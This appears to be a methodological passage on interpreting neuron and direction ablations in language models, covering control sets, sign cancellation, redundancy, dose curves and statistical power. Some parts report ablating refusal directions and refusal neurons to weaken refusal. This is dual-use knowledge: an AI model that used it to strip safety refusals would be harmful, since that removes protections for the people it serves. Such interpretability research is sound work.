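Nakamura favours redundancy, in which several directions can each support refusal, but notes that the data do not exclude other explanations. Redundancy fits the late part of the curve well, where refusal collapses only after ten to twenty directions are removed, but it doesn't explain why refusal rose when the number removed went from three to five. This rebound may be specific to Llama. In Qwen-2.5-7B, refusal fell steadily under the same procedure, from 0.92 with one direction removed to 0.01 with twenty, and in Gemma-2-9B removing one direction was enough to end refusal.

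Nakamura also removed the first five directions one at a time. The refusal rate was 0.97 with all directions intact, 0.84 without the first, 0.99 without the second, and 0.94 without the third, fourth or fifth. If these changes added up, removing the first three directions together would give a rate of 0.83, close to the measured 0.80, but removing all five would give 0.77, far below the measured 0.92. The single removals give no evidence that the fourth or fifth direction opposes refusal. But refusal had almost no room to rise above the intact rate, so removing one direction at a time could hardly have revealed a suppressor.

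Ablating each sign separately requires giving each direction a sign, but a singular vector u and its opposite −u describe the same direction. The sign can come from the direction's effect on a separate refusal direction v. Removing u_i from an activation h subtracts (u_i·h)(u_i·v) from h's projection onto v. The direction promotes refusal if this amount is positive and suppresses it if the amount is negative. Because the singular vectors are perpendicular, removing several of them within one layer subtracts exactly the sum of their amounts.

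The researcher would then remove the promoting directions alone, the suppressing directions alone, and both together, using prompts that the intact model refuses about half the time so that the refusal rate can rise or fall. If the two groups cancel, removing only the suppressing directions should raise the rate. If removing the fourth and fifth directions raises it only after the first three have been removed, the directions interact, and fixed contributions of opposite sign cannot explain the rebound. If no removal raises the rate and the rebound disappears in a larger sample, redundancy remains the better explanation of the late collapse.

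## Controls and decision criteria for telling the explanations apart

The effect of an ablation means little without knowing the effect of ablating other neurons in the same way. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* replaced the activations of the 1 percent of units most involved in each of several grammatical phenomena with average values. Accuracy fell by 7.88 percent on average. Doing the same to random units lowered it by 5.82 percent, so about three quarters of the loss was not specific to the selected units.

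### What a random set has to match

A control set should contain as many neurons as the target set, because removing more of a network does more general damage. In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) zeroed 90 units in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that are highly active on every kind of task, and accuracy fell to zero on all four of their benchmarks. Zeroing 90 random units changed accuracy by at most 2.2 points, and much larger random sets did not reproduce the collapse either. In Qwen3-8B, however, zeroing 126 random units lowered accuracy on a mathematics test from 94.2 to 63.8 percent but left accuracy on a general knowledge test unchanged, so the control has to be evaluated on the same behaviour measure as the target ablation.

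The control neurons should also come from the same layers as the target neurons. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) removed six random layers from a small Qwen model in each of five trials. The trial that removed layer 0 gave a perplexity of 204,370, while the others averaged about 350. If a target set lies in late layers and its random control includes neurons from early layers, the target will look unimportant.

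Differences in layer depth can also create an effect that seems to have another cause. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, found that concept directions rotate from layer to layer before they settle. In 341 of 493 combinations of concept and model, ablating the direction just after it had settled suppressed the concept more than ablating it where the concept was easiest to separate. But the settled layers were also deeper. Ablating there suppressed the concept more than ablating at control layers of similar depth in only 263 of the 493 comparisons, which is no better than chance.

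Zeroing strongly active neurons does more damage, whatever they represent. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) looked for neurons in OpenCoder-1.5B, a code model, that respond to particular Python constructs. One version of the method compares a neuron's response with its usual variation at similar positions in the code. A cruder version uses its variation at all positions, and also selects neurons that are strongly active only because of their position. Zeroing the neurons selected by the cruder version raised the loss by a median of 0.73 nats more than zeroing random ones, compared with 0.40 nats for the finer version.

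How often a unit is active also matters, because ablating a unit that is inactive on the test prompts removes nothing. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) studied 26 features linked to self-correction in Llama-3.3-70B, found with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of learned features. It compared them with three random sets of 26 features that were active about as often and as strongly. Ablating the selected features made the model correct itself much less often, but ablating the random sets did not.

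Neurons with equal activations can write very different amounts along v. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) shifted the activations of language-specific neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, then shifted equally many random neurons in the same layers by the same number of their own standard deviations. Shifting the random neurons did about 1 percent as much damage, so the size of the activation shift can't explain the result. But the random neurons may have had small output weights, so the same shift would have moved the residual stream less.

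Matching the absolute contribution, |c_i·a_i|, removes that difference but also changes what the control tests. If the control neurons write as much along v as the target neurons do, with the same signs, ablating either set moves the projection by the same amount. If the behaviour depends only on the projection, it should also change equally. An equal effect would show that the two sets are interchangeable, not that the target set is unimportant.

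A researcher needs to ablate two control sets of neurons. The first matches the target neurons in number, layer and activation size but writes little along the concept direction v, so ablating it measures general damage. The second matches the target neurons in those same three properties and also in the size and sign of their contributions along v, so ablating it tests whether the target neurons matter for anything beyond what they add to the projection.

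Ignoring the signs can distort the comparison between target and control neurons in either direction. Ablating fifty promoters that contribute +1 each lowers the projection by 50. Ablating fifty control neurons with contributions of the same size but random signs moves it up or down by only five or six on average. The promoters would seem about nine times as important, although the individual contributions are equally large. If the target set has mixed signs and the control neurons all have the same sign, the target will seem less important than the control.

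The neurons that contribute most often can't be compared with controls of equal contribution, because no other neurons in the model contribute as much. One substitute is a set of neurons that the same method selects for a different concept. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) ranked the neurons of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct by a signed estimate of their influence and kept the top 0.1 percent on the positive side for each domain. Ablating the language neurons lowered accuracy by 19.6 points on language tasks and by 0.4 points on tasks from other domains. In every domain, ablating the selected neurons affected that domain's tasks more than others, whether the replacement value was zero, the mean or the value from another prompt. This kind of control has the same number of neurons and the same selection rule, including its preference for one sign, but its neurons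 may be in different layers.

### Random sets with long-tailed effects

Wilam also ran enough random ablations to show how widely their effects vary. For each of 16 Python constructs, Wilam zeroed the 5 percent of neurons that responded most strongly to it (7,373 neurons) and measured the loss at positions where the grammar fixes the next token. Wilam then did the same with random sets of equal size. At the end of the main training run, zeroing the target neurons raised the loss by a median of 0.40 nats more than zeroing random sets did on average, and the increase exceeded the random average for 14 of the 16 constructs.

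The effects of the random sets had a long tail because a few sets included neurons that the model depends on heavily. The standard deviation kept growing as Wilam drew more sets, so a target set reported as "five standard deviations above random" would get a different score if more sets were drawn.

Ranks avoid this problem, but they need many draws. If a target set does more damage than all n random sets, its p-value is 1/(n + 1), the lowest possible. With the 320 random sets that Wilam used to test constructs individually, that minimum is 1/321, or about 0.003115. Only 2 of the 16 constructs exceeded every random set early in training, and 8 did so at each of two later checkpoints. All of these remained significant at 0.05 after a Holm correction, which sets a stricter threshold when there are many tests. For 16 tests the strictest threshold is 0.05/16 = 0.003125, so 320 sets were barely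 enough, and no construct could have passed with 200.

The eight constructs that did not pass at the end of training are not evidence of redundancy. Wilam selected neurons by how they respond and matched the random sets to them only in number. Some of the selected neurons may write nothing relevant, and others may write in opposing directions.

### Why a random direction is a weak baseline

Studies of concept directions often use a random direction as the control, which makes almost any concept direction look important, as in Oskin's comparison. Let u be a random unit vector in a stream with d dimensions. Removing u from an activation h lowers its projection s onto v by (u·h)(u·v), which averages s/d over all possible u. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, that average is about 0.02 percent of the projection, whether or not v tracks a concept that the model uses.

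Henry compared removing the concept direction with removing random directions for 17 concepts in 29 models. The comparison used separation, the distance between the average activations with and without the concept, relative to the variation within each group. Removing the concept direction reduced separation in the final layer by a mean of 66.3 percent, while removing random directions reduced it by 0.07 percent. In each of 472 combinations of concept and model, removing the concept direction reduced separation more than removing any of ten random directions. Henry had left out the other 21 combinations, in which removing the concept direction didn't reduce separation at all.

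The median ratio between the two effects was about 2,550, but Henry doesn't treat it as an effect size because doubling a model's width roughly doubles the ratio. The experiment rules out the idea that removing any direction would destroy separation. Henry did not measure behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show that the concept direction matters for it. The comparison also favoured the concept direction, which was defined as the direction along which the two averages differed in the layer where Henry computed it.

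*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) considers a random direction a suitable control because it is nearly perpendicular to the concept direction, with a cosine of 0 ± 0.02 in Qwen3-4B, but this also makes it a weak control. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) is more cautious about its own control, a random subspace with as many dimensions as the one it removed. The random subspace carried a much smaller share of the activations, so the comparison could not show whether the effect was specific to the removed subspace or would occur with any subspace the model measurably uses. The study also drew only one random subspace, so it could not measure how much the effects vary from one random subspace to another.

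A stronger control is a direction that roughly matches v in activation variance. Jiang used random directions whose variance was within 20 percent of the probe direction's. Ablating them reduced the model's accuracy above chance by at most 0.4 percent in all 32 combinations of model, task and layer. Shuffling the texts' labels and recomputing the difference of means also gives a comparable direction, one that tends to have high variance but does not track the concept.

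### The order of the tests

Some tests are informative only after others have ruled out simpler explanations, and some take much less work than others. The following order takes both into account.

1. **Ablate the direction v.** If the behaviour survives, the way neurons write along v can't explain it. The researcher should then go straight to refitting a probe.
2. **Ablate the group and read the projection right after the ablated layers.** This needs no extra run. A clear fall leaves redundancy and self-repair as the main candidates, while an unchanged projection leaves cancellation and neurons that respond without writing.
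3. **Ablate each sign separately.** If the signs cancel, the two runs move the projection in opposite directions. If the neurons write nothing along v, neither run moves it. This has to come before the dose curve, because a curve that mixes the signs can look the same under redundancy and cancellation.
4. **Trace the dose curve for each sign.** The promoter curve shows how much the model can lose before the behaviour changes.
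5. **Compare joint with summed effects.** Under redundancy, the two differ only after the surplus has run out, so the researcher needs the dose curve to choose a large enough group.
6. **Freeze the later layers.** This distinguishes surplus neurons in the intact model from later components that respond to the damage. It is worth the extra work only if the projection fell and the behaviour did not.
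7. **Refit a probe after removing v.** The new probe shows whether the concept is still readable elsewhere in the layer. Jiang recommends doing this before interpreting any direction ablation, since it takes only one probe fit.

The researcher has to choose how to measure behaviour before the first test, because the measure can determine whether the result is null. Liu and colleagues ablated fifty refusal neurons and tested the model on 520 harmful prompts. The reply format changed on 80 percent of the prompts, but the model complied with only three. Counting only harmful answers would therefore have shown almost no effect. The token used to define refusal also affects which neurons rank highest. When Liu and colleagues used a different token, only 30 percent of the top fifty neurons stayed the same.

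*From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) gives a good example of a direction ablation. On 100 mildly awkward requests, Llama-3.3-70B answered 42 with a clarifying question. Jalal-Kamali computed a difference-of-means direction from half the requests, removed it at all 80 layers while the model answered the other half, then swapped the halves.

| Requests answered with a question, out of 50 | Intact | Direction removed | Random direction removed |
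|---|---|---|---|
| First half held out | 21 | 9 | 19 |
| Second half held out | 23 | 5 | 23 |

The two directions had a cosine of 0.82, so both halves of the data produced nearly the same direction. Removing the random direction changed the wording of 42 and 44 of the 50 answers, so the control did alter the computation. However, the control used only one random direction, which was not matched for variance. Some clarifying questions remained, and a refitted probe could test whether the model also reads the concept from another direction.

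### The decision table

The table gives the result each explanation predicts when a group ablation has left the behaviour unchanged. The predictions assume that v is a difference of means and that the behaviour measure can rise as well as fall.

| Explanation | Remove v | Projection after group ablation | Each sign alone | Promoter dose curve | Joint against summed effects | Later layers frozen | New probe after removing v |
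|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Behaviour fails | Falls | Promoters: no change at first | Flat, then falls | Joint loss is larger after the surplus runs out | No change for copies, failure for later backups | Finds nothing |
| Sign cancellation | Behaviour fails | Unchanged | Opposite shifts of similar size | Falls from the start | Equal, with losses and gains | No change | Finds nothing |
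| Self-repair | Behaviour fails with v removed at every layer | Falls, may recover later | Small shifts | Shallow fall | Varies | Behaviour falls | Finds nothing in that layer |
| Survival outside the direction | Behaviour survives | May fall | Projection shifts, behaviour does not | Flat | Both near zero | No change | Finds the concept |
| Responding without writing | Behaviour fails | Unchanged | No shift for either sign | Flat | All near zero | No change | Finds nothing |

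No single column separates all five rows. Removing v identifies survival outside the direction, and the projection then splits the other four explanations into two pairs. Separating the signs distinguishes cancellation from neurons that only respond, and freezing the later layers distinguishes surplus copies from self-repair. A backup neuron in a later layer counts as both redundancy and self-repair, so it fits both rows.

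Replacing a neuron's activation with a value close to the original produces the results in the last row even if the neuron writes strongly along v, so the researcher should check the replacement values first.

Two cells depend on how the researcher found v. If v comes from a trained probe, a new probe will often find the concept again under every explanation, as in nearly all of Jiang's experiments. Removing v may also do little if the activations hardly vary along it. Jiang treats a single-direction ablation as uninformative when the variance along v is less than three times the variance along a random direction.

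### The tests on Models R and C

In the invented Models R and C, ablating the four neurons with the largest absolute contributions leaves y at 10. The full series of tests separates them:

| Test | Model R | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | s = 14, y = 10 | s = 10, y = 10 |
| Remove v | s = 0, y = 0 | s = 0, y = 0 |
| Remove the four largest | s = 10, y = 10 | s = 10, y = 10 |
| Remove the two largest promoters | s = 12, y = 10 | s = −1, y = −1 |
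| Remove the two largest suppressors | R has none | s = 21, y = 10 |
| Remove four units of +1 | s = 10, y = 10 | s = 6, y = 6 |
| Remove five units of +1 | s = 9, y = 9 | s = 5, y = 5 |
| Loss of s for the four largest: summed, joint | 4, 4 | 0, 0 |
| Loss of y for the four largest: summed, joint | 0, 0 | 11, 0 |
| Freeze later layers | No change | No change |
| New probe after removing v | Finds nothing | Finds nothing |

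Removing v doesn't distinguish the models, and neither do the last two tests, because the concept lies only along v and no later component responds. The projection after the group ablation is enough to distinguish them, and testing the positive and negative contributions separately then shows why the projection did not change in C.

The ceiling makes the comparison of joint and summed effects misleading if the researcher measures only y. The four single ablations in C lower y by 11 in total, but the joint ablation doesn't lower it at all. The losses in s add exactly.

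Ablating random sets of neurons also helps tell the explanations apart. In R, removing any four neurons leaves y at 10. In C, removing four of the small units lowers y to 6, so the four smallest contributors matter more as a group than the four largest. Of the 1,001 possible sets of four among C's fourteen neurons, 695 lower y when removed, and the average loss over all 1,001 is about 4. If a target set does clearly less damage than random sets from the same layer, that suggests cancellation, whereas under redundancy small sets of either kind do little. The contrast will be weaker in a real model, where most random neurons write hardly anything along v.

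### When a concept is both redundant and subject to cancellation

A null result can depend on both redundancy and cancellation. Suppose a third model, Model B, has the same readout and contributions of +6, +5, −4, −4 and eleven of +1. Its projection s is 14, and y is 10. Removing the four largest contributors lowers s to 11 and leaves y at 10. Removing only the two large promoters lowers both s and y to 3. Removing the two suppressors as well therefore offsets 8 of the 11 lost from s, and y would still have fallen without the model's surplus of 4.

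The general condition is simple if the contributions are fixed. Let P be the total contribution of the ablated promoters, N the total size of the ablated suppressors' contributions, and q the surplus, meaning how far s can fall before the behaviour changes. The group ablation has no effect when

P − N ≤ q

| Model | P | N | q | What the null result requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 4 | 0 | 4 | Redundancy |
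| C | 11 | 11 | 0 | Cancellation |
| B | 11 | 8 | 4 | Both |

Redundancy alone is enough to produce the null result if P ≤ q, and cancellation alone is enough if P ≤ N. Both conditions can hold at once, for instance when P, N and q are all 4. It then makes no sense to ask which explanation is the true one, because either would have produced the null result without the other.

A researcher can compute P and N directly from the contributions, and can estimate q without ablating any neurons by subtracting a growing fraction of the projection from the stream and noting where the behaviour starts to change. Jalal-Kamali ran a similar experiment by adding multiples of the clarifying-question direction at layer 40, where the activations had a median length of about 12.

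| Amount added along v | −12 | −6 | −3 | 0 | +3 | +6 | +12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests answered with a question | 0% | 4% | 16% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 86% |

The curve has no flat stretch around zero, so for this set of requests, a surplus along v could not have hidden a loss of 3 units. If ablating a group of neurons removed that much and the rate stayed at 40 percent, something other than copies of the kind found in Model R would have to explain it. Individual requests may still have a surplus, because the rate averages over prompts close to the threshold and prompts far from it.

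The condition fails if other components change their output after the ablation. Backup components increase the effective surplus, and the output of a suppressor that follows a promoter shrinks when the promoter is ablated. Freezing the later layers before measuring the effect removes both complications, except for responses within the ablated layers.

Mixed cases can be hard to interpret, as Henry found when he removed concept directions at several depths in three models. In two of the models, removing the directions at all the chosen layers suppressed the concept less, on average, than removing the best single one, and the joint ablation did not do better in any of 26 cases. In the third, Qwen2.5-7B, it did better in 13 of 16 cases. The first pattern looks like opposing effects and the second like redundancy. But Henry computed each direction in the intact model, and removing a direction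 at an early layer changes the later activations, so the later directions may no longer have matched the concept. Recomputing them after each ablation would test this.

### How large an experiment a claim needs

Showing that an ablation changed a behaviour requires different evidence from showing that it did not. To test for a change, researchers can run the same prompts through the intact and ablated models and apply McNemar's exact test, which uses only the answers that changed. If all the changes are in one direction, at least six are needed to reach p < 0.05. Jalal-Kamali calculated the chance of detecting a difference between rates of 0 and 30 percent at a threshold of 0.001, a stricter level suited to many comparisons. The chance was 1.7 percent with 20 prompts, 92 percent with 50, and above 99.99 percent with 100.

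A non-significant result from 20 prompts is therefore very weak evidence that neurons are redundant. To support a null result, the researcher has to show that any remaining effect is small. If an ablation changes none of 16 answers, the true rate of change could still be as high as 17 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence. With 100 unchanged answers, the limit is 3 percent. Continuous measures, such as the gap between two token scores, can detect effects too small to change an answer.

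No fixed percentage suits every behaviour, so the researcher should choose δ, the smallest loss that would count as an effect, before running the ablation. Each claim then has its own criteria, which the researcher should check on prompts not used to select the neurons:

| Claim | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| The group ablation had no effect | The whole 95 percent interval for the change lies between −δ and +δ |
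| Redundancy | The group ablation had no effect, the projection fell clearly, and removing more promoters causes a loss above δ and above the matched controls |
| Sign cancellation | The group ablation had no effect, the projection barely moved, and removing the promoters alone causes a loss above δ |
| Both | The group ablation had no effect, and P is larger than both N and q |

If cancellation is the explanation, removing only the suppressors should also raise the projection by about as much as removing the promoters lowers it. The behaviour may not increase if it is already at its ceiling.

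The number of random sets needed depends on the number of claims being tested. A single test at the 0.05 level needs at least 19 sets, and m tests with a Holm correction need at least 20m − 1. With ten random directions, Henry could not get a p-value below 1/11, about 0.09, for any one combination of concept and model, even though the concept direction outperformed them every time. His conclusion rests on consistency across 472 combinations, much as Wilam's rests on 14 of 16 constructs. Such results support a claim about concepts in general, but not about each concept individually.

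Testing one model on more prompts is no substitute for testing more models, because the effect of an ablation can vary widely between them. Jiang trained four copies of a small Mamba model on parity, and erasing the concept removed an average of 0.46 of their above-chance accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.40. In another small Mamba model, the result depended on which of two neighbouring layers was chosen, and that choice varied with the random seed. Probes were perfectly accurate at both layers, but removing the probe direction caused a 12 to 14 percent drop at one and no drop at the other. Jiang avoids this by always using the shallowest layer whose probe accuracy is within half a point of the best.
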